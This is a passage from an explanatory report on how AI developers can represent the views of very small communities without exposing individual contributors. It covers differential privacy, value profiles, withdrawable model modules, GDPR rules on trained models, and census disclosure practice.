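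For each person, the method scores the quality of the labels as 1 minus their average squared error. At the study's main setting, someone with a score of 0.6 gets about four times the weight of someone with a score of 0.9 if the expected improvement is the same. With human answers for 20 percent of comparisons, the method closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. But this training test used simulated people, and the method needs a profile and many comparisons for each person.

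The method could also overlook the people with the most unexpected views, because it uses other AI models to estimate where the labels are wrong. Suppose all the models assign a 95 percent probability to a woman preferring A, but she prefers B. The method would estimate a squared error of about 0.05, while the true error is 0.90. It would therefore prioritize asking someone for whom the models assign each option a 50 percent probability, because the estimated error there is 0.25.

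**Distributional pluralism** requires knowing how common each view is. A developer can learn this from counts without keeping individual records. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target share for each view and penalizing the chatbot for straying from it. In theory, this produces a compromise between the target and the result of ordinary RLHF. If RLHF leaves B at 0.3 percent and the target is 5 percent, weighting the two equally in their formula puts B at about 1.2 percent. The penalty does little for very rare views, since dropping one that 0.1 percent of people hold adds only about 0.001 to the measure of distance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for separate evidence that views present in the population haven't disappeared from the model's answers.

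Whether minority views appear also depends on how a developer asks for the distribution of opinions. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), post-trained models are better at estimating what share of a population holds each opinion, while base models are better suited to producing answers that vary as the population's do. For example, a chatbot might estimate that 5 percent of people prefer option B but never give B as its own answer.

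Nobody knows how common a view is within a tiny group. If three of a community's five contributors would refuse a treatment, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all members who would refuse runs from 15 to 95 percent. The frequency of a rare view in the whole population is also uncertain. If one person in a random survey of 50,000 expresses a view, between about 25 and 5,600 people in a country of 50 million could plausibly hold it. If nobody in the survey expresses it, as many as 3,000 people could still hold it.

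## Which methods can carry rare views while storing less about each person?

The theorems that tie accuracy to memorization apply when a developer trains one model on raw records, the model answers from its parameters alone, and some groups have a single contributor. Developers can change any of these conditions, or keep them all and choose whether small groups lose accuracy or privacy.

### Recruiting more members

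The simplest method is to find more contributors, so that no community is represented by only one person. With ten contributors from a community instead of one, a private method's chance of giving the community's answer at ε = 1 rises from 15 to 94 percent, and a model without a privacy guarantee can store far less about each person.

A larger random sample is a wasteful way to find nine more people, since the whole survey would have to be ten times as large. A developer who works with the community's own organizations needs to recruit only those nine. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) paid participants $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). At that rate, nine more people would cost $540 in fees.

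Targeted recruitment has its own risks. Recruiting ten people instead of one from a community of 1,000 raises the chance that any given member took part from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the recruiter's contact list identifies people as members. Ten people from one congregation also count for less than ten independent contributors. Recruitment doesn't help a community with only five living members, or one contributor who disagrees with the other nine.

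### Writing the view down first

Brown and colleagues' result depends on a learner that can't identify which details of a record matter, but the person who contributed the record often can. For example, she might know that her answer about end-of-life care comes from her religion and has nothing to do with the ward where her father died. If she writes down what members of her faith believe about dying and why, a developer can train on that statement and leave out the 190 irrelevant details in her record.

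Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, automated this step. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a description of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other people's data, uses the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. On the question of whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the second model gave "immoral" a probability of 94 percent for a profile that put the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" a probability of 92 percent for one that stressed individual liberty.

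The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the second model's predictions. On four large datasets, profiles from Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings. Profiles from two smaller models didn't help on one of the four, which covered the safety of chatbot conversations.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing personal profiles with a few shared ones, partly for privacy. Their algorithm starts with 100 profiles, picks the two, four or eight that together predict everyone best, and assigns each person to one. Two shared profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information on chatbot safety and 51 percent on US political opinions, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. Shared profiles were much less predictive on hate speech and moral judgments. The moral dataset is the closest of the four to a long tail, because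 its "raters" are about 4,500 separate values, rights and duties rather than people.

Shared profiles carry rare views poorly because the algorithm minimizes total error. It favors a profile that fits a thousand people slightly better over one that fits a single person perfectly. The only person who holds a rare view is therefore assigned whichever common profile is least wrong about her.

A personal profile, by contrast, states outright what could only be inferred from her ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want their underlying values exposed, and that the first model may guess arbitrarily when several values would explain the same ratings. They suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles. But even a profile she wrote herself leaves label memorization unchanged, because if she is the only source, the view it states is still hers.

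Once other members approve the statement, it belongs to a group, but the result depends heavily on who votes. Some projects have a whole public draft a "constitution", a set of principles for a model to follow. If 50,000 people vote on one, a principle that only the community's 50 members support gets 0.1 percent of the vote. Wu and Bodhwani caution against assuming that broad agreement or a collective constitution preserves the full range of disagreement. A community can avoid the public vote by drafting its own statement, but its own dissenters can then be outvoted in the same way. The value-profile study didn't test whether people recognized themselves in the text, so it doesn't show how well a drafted statement would represent them.

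### Keeping testimony outside the model

A developer can store what people say in a database, rather than train on it, and copy the relevant parts into the prompt when someone asks a question. The model can then use that text as well as its parameters to answer.

Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 US adults in this way. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions, and the researchers put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5. They then asked the model to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person would.

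| Information in the prompt | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Full interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, so demographics added almost nothing to accuracy. The summaries did nearly as well as the transcripts, which suggests a developer could store a list of facts and discard the person's own words.

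This method moves the privacy problem to the database. Even after good compression, a lone contributor's transcript takes up tens of thousands of bits, far more than a trained model would need under the theorems. Feldman's measure of label memorization also gives the same result as before when applied to the model and database together, because the system gives her community's answer if her record is in the database and guesses if it isn't.

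The advantage is that a developer can log every use of a record and restrict who can query it. Deleting the record also removes its effect on later answers, if no copies or summaries remain. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, and the participants' consent allows only academic use. Records would be harder to protect in a public chatbot, because any user whose question brings up a record can learn something about it from the reply.

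Users could also learn things that the contributor never said. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to another four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

It isn't clear how well the method works for very small groups. Compared with demographics alone, interviews combined with survey answers narrowed the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, which is a bad sign for communities defined by religion.

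For large groups, developers may not need individual testimony. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a simulation built without interviews or individual training records got the direction of group differences right 84.3 percent of the time. That test used kinds of surveys that the system had been trained on, and nobody publishes such surveys for a community of 50.

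### Modules that owners can withdraw

A developer can also confine a community's data to one part of a model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains a small language model on each community's texts. The small models comment on a question, and a larger model summarizes their comments, picks the one that best fits the user's request, or combines them in proportion to each community's size. The system was tested on predicting the most common survey answers of US demographic groups, using six small models trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent with Llama 2 and from 53 to 56 percent with ChatGPT, both now old models.

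*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) puts the modules inside one model, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. Each data owner downloads a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on their own computers. The owner gives the developer the expert and a row of numbers the router uses to select it. To withdraw, the owner has the developer delete both.

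In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computing power and 46.3 with the same amount. When the researchers removed a news-trained expert from a larger version of the combined model, its news writing got worse and its performance on other tasks barely changed.

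An expert can leak its training data while it is part of the model. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 math documents and counted how many the models could reproduce almost exactly in ten attempts.

| Model | Documents recovered |
|---|---|
| Public model that had not seen the math data | 0.1% |
| Combined model with the math expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the math data | 1.6% |

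So modules still need to memorize, but what they memorize doesn't have to be permanently mixed in with everything else in the model. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which again limits how well rare views can be represented.

Very small groups have a more basic problem, which is too little data. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, while ten interviews like those by Park and colleagues come to about 65,000 words, hundreds of thousands of times less. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found that experts with little data did badly without a shared core to build on, because each had to learn the basics separately. The paper's own system has such a core, and removing a module from it had nearly the same effect as never training on that module's data.

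Clean withdrawal may also be harder for values than for facts. FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on owners not changing the shared parts of the model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that leaving these parts unchanged works in pretraining but not in post-training, where developers usually shape a model's values. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the token input and output layers frozen, and 46.4 without freezing them. If a community's training changes shared layers, deleting its expert leaves those changes behind. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) likewise describes unlearning as imperfect when the shared parameters remain an average over all the experts, including the removed one.

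### Private training on survey answers

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, tested private training on human values using the World Values Survey. They reworded each of 94 questions 20 times and trained language models to predict the median answer of a group's members.

Qi and colleagues began with an attack on a model fine-tuned on the average answers of different regions. The attacker reconstructs each region's pattern of preferences from the model and uses these patterns to tell which region a record came from. The researchers report that the attack identifies the region with high probability, but it does not identify the person.

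They then compared three defenses:

- **Randomized response** replaces each group answer with a random one some of the time. With four options and ε = 1, it keeps the true answer 48 percent of the time.
- **The exponential mechanism** draws the group's answer from its members' votes.
- **DP-SGD** leaves the answers alone and adds noise during training.

On held-out questions, a model trained without privacy was off by an average of 9.2 percent of the answer scale. Randomized response's lowest error was 8.9 percent, at ε = 16. The exponential mechanism reached 12.9 percent at ε = 32, and DP-SGD reached 14.5 percent at ε = 513. The exponential mechanism probably did worse because it favors the most common answer, while the test scored models against the median.

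A second test used national opinion polls and compared the model's whole distribution of answers with the real one. The table shows the total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.372 before training and 0.182 after training without privacy protection.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 0.293 | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.315 | 0.228 | 0.193 |

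Randomized response appears to reduce performance very little at ε = 5 and above, but at those settings it also changes very few answers. With four options, it changes about 2 percent of answers at ε = 5, and Qi and colleagues calculate that at ε = 9 it would change fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels. A model trained on almost unaltered answers should be about as vulnerable to the attack as before, but the study doesn't report running the attack on the private models.

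The guarantee is also weaker than ε suggests, because it covers a single training label, while each group answer appears in 20 rewordings. If the method scrambles each copy separately, as its formula implies, then at ε = 1 nine or ten of the 20 copies keep the true answer, and each wrong answer appears in three or four. A model could then recover the true answer by learning the most common label. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that protecting everything from one respondent multiplies ε by the number of records, though they think removing names limits the practical risk.

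The study doesn't report results for minority answers, and its main test can't detect them. If 60 percent of a region chooses 1 on a four-point scale and 40 percent chooses 4, the label is the median, 1, which doesn't reflect the 40 percent. In the polling test, strict privacy made the models' answers more varied. On average, the models put 75 percent of the probability on their top answer with weak privacy and less than 51 percent with strict privacy, compared with 58 percent in the real data. But randomized response adds variety by making all the wrong answers equally likely, so a model's answers can become more varied without the model having learned what any minority thinks.

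The limits on private learning still apply. The method works because whole countries and regions have enough respondents to outweigh the noise. With ten possible answers and ε = 1, randomized response would keep the answer of the survey's lone contributor 23 percent of the time.

### Synthetic data and minimum group sizes

A developer may not need the original records to train a model. A differentially private method can generate artificial records with similar statistics, or publish a summary of what people said, and the model can train on those instead. Differential privacy carries over to anything made from the method's output, so the later training needs no further protection. But the generator also learns under differential privacy, and it can't pass on a rare view it failed to learn. It might also generate something else in its place, as the private models did in the Wikipedia experiments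 by Ramesh and colleagues.

Summaries often omit groups below a minimum size, such as ten contributors. This removes the rarest views, which together can make up a large share of the data. In Feldman's long-tailed example, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, a minimum of ten examples per subpopulation would remove about 40 percent of the examples, and a minimum of five would remove about 32 percent.

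A fixed minimum isn't a strict privacy guarantee. If a view disappears from a monthly summary, someone who knows that one member has just withdrawn can conclude that she held it. Adding noise to the counts prevents this but requires a higher threshold. At ε = 1, with the threshold of about 14 calculated earlier, a free-text view with ten supporters would appear in the summary less than 1 percent of the time. If the same ten people chose their answer on a form with ten options, it would usually be detected. A developer who wants to protect small groups and still learn their views should therefore ask specific questions, although whoever writes the form must already know of a view to include it.

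These deletions barely change overall accuracy scores. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction's total variation distance from the real distribution is only 0.1, but it omits the answer chosen by one person in ten. Merging a small group with a larger one, instead of deleting it, keeps its members in the total, but the summary then reports the larger group's view in place of theirs.

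### Different privacy levels for different groups

A developer could try to even out the accuracy losses from private training by giving small groups a larger ε. In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) show how to give each person a separate ε within one run of DP-SGD. One version puts the records of people with a larger ε in more training batches. The other raises the cap on their gradients, so the noise hides less of them. Under the approximate formula they use, doubling how often a record appears makes its privacy bound about four times weaker.

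The separate caps that Xu and colleagues set for each group also make privacy unequal. The caps are meant to equalize the loss of accuracy across groups, so the groups that private training harms least contribute less to the model and get stronger protection than the groups it harms most.

Small groups then gain accuracy by giving up privacy. In the survey example, with the exponential mechanism, five people need ε = 2 to get the accuracy that ten contributors get at ε = 1, and one person needs ε = 10. At ε = 10, that one person's record can make an outcome 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly any protection. Boenisch and colleagues observe that people with unusual data may need more privacy than others.

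Boenisch and colleagues designed their method for people who choose their own ε, which makes the trade easier to defend. Some members of a community might well accept less privacy to have a model describe it correctly. Boenisch and colleagues still want a regulator to ensure that people who ask for the least protection get enough. They also recommend keeping everyone's choice of ε secret, since the choice itself may reveal something sensitive.

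Developers can also equalize privacy instead of accuracy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) modifies DP-SGD to reduce differences in privacy risk between groups at ε = 1. On two image datasets, this lowered accuracy by about 2 percent, in addition to the 2 percent lost with ordinary DP-SGD.

### Comparing the methods

Some of these methods work better together. Ten recruited community members could approve a shared statement, and the developer could keep it in a database where the community can edit or delete it. The model would then not need any of the members' personal details, but anyone who can query the system could still learn the view and apply it to members who never took part.

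| Method | Protection for contributors | If the community has one contributor | Can she withdraw later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting more members | Each person affects the model less | No help until others join | Only through retraining or unlearning, but the model depends on her less |
| Written statements and value profiles | Leave out irrelevant details, with no formal guarantee | Can carry the view, which is still hers alone | Yes, if the text stays out of training |
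| Testimony outside the model | Depends on access controls | Can carry the view in full | Yes, if no copies remain |
| Withdrawable modules | Keep data separate, with differential privacy as an option | Too little data for a module of her own | Yes, if training left the shared layers alone |
| Private training on survey answers | Formal, but weak for a person with many answers | Mostly loses the view at a small ε | Only through retraining |
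| Synthetic data and minimum group sizes | Strong, if the counts include noise | Deletes the view | Not from copies already published |
| Different privacy levels | Weakest for the smallest groups | Carries the view only at an ε that protects her very little | Only through retraining |

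## What follows for those who collect and govern data from small groups?

When a view comes from only one contributor, none of these methods can represent it and also hide that person's identity from everyone. Someone has to decide whether to use the view anyway, and European data protection law has some of the most detailed rules for that decision.

### When does a trained model hold personal data?

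The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous information, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous doesn't need a legal basis to run it and has no duty to delete anyone's data from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has set out when a model counts as anonymous.

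The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that trained models are not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone may still be able to obtain them. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, "for any data subject", that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including other information they may have.

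According to the EDPB, a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, such as one that mimics a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. The same reasoning probably applies to a model that predicts how "annotator 72" would rate a comment, if anyone can still connect the number to a person.

For other models, authorities judge case by case from the developer's documentation. They look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether training used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Output filters can reduce leaks through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights. If the documentation doesn't show that the protections work, an authority can find a breach of the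 GDPR's accountability rule.

The words "any data subject" matter most for small groups. Suppose an attack on the survey model recovers the lone contributor's answer and nobody else's. An audit of random records would almost certainly miss her, but the model would still fail the test. The EDPB lists the uniqueness of training records among the factors authorities should consider.

Differential privacy suits this test better than an average does, because it limits the risk for every contributor, including the most unusual one. But the EDPB doesn't specify how small the risk must be. At ε = 0.1, a private model can return the lone contributor's answer at most 11 percent of the time, barely more often than a blind guess would. A developer could easily defend that figure, but the model would have learned almost nothing about the view of the contributor's community.

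A model that reliably gives a survey participant's answer is personal data only if someone can also connect the answer to her. If the community has 1,000 members and nobody knows which of them took part, "a member would refuse" doesn't identify anyone. But a nurse who knows who filled in the survey can connect the answer to her. The developer often can't know what the people around her know, so it is safer to treat such a model as personal data. This means the GDPR applies to the model, not that the model is illegal.

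### The case that weights store nothing

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data because it contains fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, makes a similar argument from US law. Most federal privacy statutes govern how particular businesses, such as hospitals or lenders, handle identifiable information. Stout concludes that liability should depend on what a model discloses. He also argues that word-for-word memorization is rare and mostly affects text that appears many times, so the people most at risk are those with a large presence online. A model is unlikely to repeat a fact about a private person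 if that fact appeared only once in its training data.

The last point agrees with the extraction studies on pretrained models. But he gives a misleading rate of 0.1 percent for a GPT-2 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, which confirmed 604 memorized passages among more than 600,000 generated texts. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those texts and found memorized passages in about a third of them. They had picked the texts most likely to contain memorized passages, so a third is too high as an overall rate, but the 0.1 percent figure wrongly treats every unchecked text as containing none.

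A bigger problem is that Stout counts only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying as memorization. A model can repeat none of the lone contributor's words and still reveal which of ten answers she chose. Stout says that verbatim copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk, so its rarity doesn't show that she is safe. US regulators have also sometimes acted against models, as in 2021, when a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

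Both positions could lead to the same result for a chatbot that readily gives her answer, since the answer is then an output. They differ over a model that holds the answer but never gives it. Under the EDPB's test, that model may still need protection, because someone could steal the weights or the developer could publish them.

### Data on beliefs, ethnicity and health

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health or sexual orientation, or data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a survey, the exception is usually explicit consent.

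The end-of-life survey contains several of these categories, and leaving out the question about religion might not help. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when someone collects data in bulk and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings all of it under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the Court requires that they intended the general public to have access to it. A developer therefore can't assume that it may use a religious forum post about dying.

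The EU is now debating changes to these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, part of which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would have been personal only for an organization that was itself reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) traces the idea to a Court of Justice case, EDPS v SRB, in which an EU agency had sent a consulting firm people's written comments with codes in place of their names. The Court held that coded data aren't always personal for everyone who receives them, but also that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it.

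Under the proposed definition, a developer who received the survey without names might have fallen outside the GDPR, even if the polling company could identify every contributor. That would have been especially risky for small communities, whose members can often recognize one another from a few details. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement of February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the proposed definition.

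The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) had put those rules in a new Article 29a.

The Council also wants the GDPR to state that developers may rely on "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to process personal data for AI. Many already do, but the German site KIberblick says in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the practice has been legally disputed. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep a right to object. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this right already exists and the text adds no real safeguard. The EDPB considers the provision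 unnecessary because the GDPR already allows legitimate interest in some cases.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then the EU institutions have to negotiate. As of December 2026, the GDPR rules still apply unchanged.

The proposed exception for sensitive data could matter more for rare perspectives. It appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft whose wording may still change. It would apply to developers who try to keep sensitive data out of a training set but find some there anyway. They would have to remove the data they find, unless the model has memorized them and removal would mean re-engineering the model. In that case, they would have to stop the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing them.

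Under the draft, this exception doesn't apply when a developer needs the sensitive data for the project's purpose. A company that scrapes the web and picks up a few religious posts could use the exception. A developer who recruits members of a religion to learn what they believe about dying could not, and would normally need their explicit consent. If a singleton's post is the model's only source for a community's view, an output filter that fully protects her also removes that view from the model's answers.

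### Erasure after training

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand that an organization delete their data in certain situations, such as when they withdraw consent and the organization has no other legal basis for processing it. Deleting a survey record is easy, but whether the developer must also change a model trained on it depends on whether the model still holds personal data about that person, since an anonymous model has none to erase.

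If a model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure extends to it in principle. The developer can retrain the model without the record or use an unlearning method, though these methods work less well on rare records. Withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but it doesn't entitle the developer to keep the data. The EDPB lets national authorities choose proportionate remedies for unlawful training case by case.

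The person may have trouble using the right. A developer who has removed the names from the survey may be unable to find her record unless she supplies details that identify it. To show that the model's weights still hold her answer, she might need access to the model and the skill to attack it.

When a community has only one contributor (k = 1), erasing her record also removes the community's view, and the other members have no say. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A researcher could invoke it most easily against a lone contributor, because nobody else's data can replace hers. She is also the person the model exposes most, so a developer should promise in advance not to use the exception against her. That promise is much easier to keep if her words are stored in a database instead of the model's weights.

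### What the census did with small counts

Official statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. If a table shows one Buddhist widow in a village, her neighbors can learn something about her from it, even if it doesn't name her. Agencies usually suppress small counts or alter them slightly.

In its public database, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts of zero to nine deaths for areas smaller than the whole country. For one set of detailed tables from the 2010 census, the Census Bureau published figures for a racial group or tribe only where it had at least 100 members in the area, so a tribe with 80 members in a county was missing from that county's tables. Hiding one number also often forces an agency to hide a second. If a table shows 60 people in total and the visible categories add up to 57, anyone can work out that the one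 hidden category contains three.

The Bureau also protected the 2010 census by swapping some households' records between places, but its own researchers later showed that this was not enough. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues reconstructed individual records from the published tables. In 70 percent of census blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify that every record was correct. Within those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95 percent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common profile on their block.

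Ruggles and Van Riper showed in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that random guessing would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported in an earlier version of this experiment. This is a strong objection to an average match rate, because guessing works well for people who resemble their neighbors. It is a weaker objection to the result for the 3.4 million, because guessing the most common profile would be wrong for every one of them.

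For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. It kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the population counts below that level. In 2019 it tested the method on 2010 data with ε = 6, and the results alarmed many users. The National Congress of American Indians warned that inaccurate counts could harm tribal nations, which use census data to plan services and receive federal housing grants based partly on that data.

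Noise added for privacy distorts data about small areas more than data about large ones. Suppose an agency publishes how many people chose each answer to one question, with ε = 1 and the most common kind of noise. Each count will be within six of the truth about 95 percent of the time. Six people are 12 percent of a tribal area of 50 but only about 0.01 percent of a city of 50,000. The census algorithm introduced a second error when it adjusted the noisy figures so that no count was negative and everything added up, which tended to raise the smallest counts and lower larger ones.

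The Bureau replied that the law forbids it to publish data that identify people, that swapping no longer met this requirement, and that it could tune the new method. It changed the algorithm's geography to handle tribal areas separately from the rest of their states. In June 2021 it also raised ε to 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for people and the rest for housing. These changes made the counts more accurate, but an ε of 17.14 allows one person's record to make an outcome about 28 million times as likely. This is a very weak formal guarantee, even if real attacks achieve far less than it permits.

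Noise added to the 2020 census to protect privacy gave Monowi, Nebraska, a population of two, although Elsie Eiler was its only resident. News reports had already made her famous for living there alone, so the noise made the official count wrong without hiding the true one.

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy in the 2020 census. A panel of three federal judges refused to block the method that June, and the state later dropped the case. In 2023 the Bureau published counts for about 1,200 tribes and Alaska Native villages, using a privacy-protecting method that gives larger groups a more detailed breakdown by age and sex. Republican groups in Florida sued over the census's use of differential privacy in 2025.

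Developers can follow the Bureau in publishing their code and measures of the error they add, whatever they think of its choice of ε. The Bureau's measures let a tribal planner see that a count of 50 might be off by several people. Users of a chatbot trained with differential privacy get no such warning when it describes a community's beliefs.

### Harm to a group when no member is exposed

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about a population. In an example from Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premium goes up. The study harmed the smoker, but it did not violate differential privacy because it would have reached the same conclusion without that person's data.

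The same can happen to the small community. If a model learns from 50 members that they refuse a certain treatment, a hospital might stop offering it to anyone who seems to belong to the community. This would affect members who never took the survey and members who would have accepted the treatment.

Some philosophers and lawyers respond that groups themselves should have a right to privacy. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot collected arguments for and against this in *Group Privacy* (2017). The term is unrelated to the mathematical property of the same name. Supporters point out that organizations often treat people as instances of a type, regardless of who they are, and that one member can't consent for the rest. The main difficulty is that algorithms create many of these types. People whose typing slows down after 10 p.m., for example, have no meetings or leaders and don't know they are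 a group. Laws against discrimination may protect them better, because nobody can exercise a group right on their behalf.

The argument is stronger for a people with its own institutions. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, and many understood that it was for a diabetes study. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented this harm, because the conclusions were about the tribe. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

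Indigenous researchers and organizations have since written general rules. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) present the best known in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*:

- **Collective benefit**: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control**: they have the right to govern data about their people, lands and cultures.
- **Responsibility**: those who use the data must show how they support the people concerned.
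- **Ethics**: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and they judge what counts as a harm or a benefit.

Unlike the GDPR, these principles cover information about a people even when it doesn't identify any living person. But they are much harder to enforce, because in most countries a developer can ignore them without breaking any law.

A community can sometimes enforce its terms by keeping the data. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases in Māori. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It declined to give them to large technology companies, and its license allows only uses that benefit Māori. The contributors trusted an organization they already knew, and an outside developer would find it hard to earn the same trust.

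A model may still describe a community that withholds its data, and may describe it badly without its input. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which language models confused the histories of different Indigenous peoples or applied Western norms to them.

Somebody also has to speak for the group. A tribal government may have a clear mandate, but a small religion may have two rival councils and many members who belong to neither. Leaders may also want to hide a disagreement. Suppose the elders approve a statement that members refuse a certain treatment, but a young woman in the community would accept that treatment. If the developer follows the elders, her view is left out.

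Some people want to be named. A woman who has spent her life arguing for her community's way of dying may regard anonymity as a kind of erasure. A reasonable rule would let her speak for herself without the community's permission, but not commit the community to her view. Her name may also reveal her family's religion, so she should at least discuss being named with them.

### A decision for the survey

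Suppose the developer wants a public chatbot to explain the small community's view of end-of-life care. The survey covers religion and health, so under the GDPR the developer needs each person's explicit consent regardless of the group's size. Nobody knows how many members will take part until the answers arrive, so the developer should ask all 50,000 people beforehand how they want their answers used if only a few people from their community take part.

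| Contributors | Ask them | Test the model | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to leave the answer out, or quote it with or without a name | Compare training with and without her record | No figures. With her consent, one person's statement |
| 5 | Whether they know each other, and whether they approve a shared text | Remove each person in turn, then all five | Reasons for each view, without counts |
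| 50 | What the community's organizations and its dissenters would accept | The same tests, plus attacks on the most exposed members | Noisy counts and the reasons for each view |

**When a group has only one contributor**, the developer should leave her answer out of training by default. If she wants to be heard, she can write a short statement for a database and remove it later if she chooses. Before she agrees, the developer should tell her plainly that people who know her may recognize her. The chatbot should present the statement as what one member said. The developer should also look for other members of the group, with her help if she offers it.

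If the developer considers training on her answer, it should fine-tune the model perhaps 20 times with her record and 20 times without it. If the model gives her answer 90 percent of the time with the record and 10 percent without it, that output depends almost entirely on her record. But with only one contributor, the test can't show whether the answer is a view her community shares or private information about her.

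The list of communities can also reveal that somebody took part, through a note such as "too few responses". To avoid this, the developer can follow the death statistics and use one label for every community with zero to nine contributors. For all of these communities, the chatbot should tell users that it has too little information about members' beliefs, instead of guessing from the majority.

The tests are more informative with five contributors. If removing any one person's data barely changes the model's answer, but removing all five people's data changes it a lot, the model has learned something from the group and depends little on any single member. Developers should judge the model by the largest change from removing one person's data, not the average change.

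Publishing the count for a group of five would still be a mistake, because a result like "all five would refuse" reveals exactly what each participant answered to anyone who knows them. Differential privacy doesn't help much, since at ε = 1 even the exponential mechanism often picks the wrong answer for a group this small. A text that the five write together is more accurate, and it can include the reasons of anyone who disagrees. If all five come from one family, the developer should treat them almost as one contributor.

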